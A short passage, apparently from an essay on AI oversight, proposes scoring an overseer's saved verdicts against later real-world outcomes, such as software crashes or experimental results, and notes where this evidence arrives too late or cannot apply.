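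Some claims that people can't judge now can be checked later. If a patch crashes after a year, or an experiment contradicts a prediction, the outcome provides a label that didn't depend on any reviewer. Developers can save the overseer's original verdicts and score them against such outcomes. This would be direct evidence on cases that were beyond human ability when the overseer judged them. The evidence comes too late where even one failure would be unacceptable, and it isn't available for questions of value that no event can settle.
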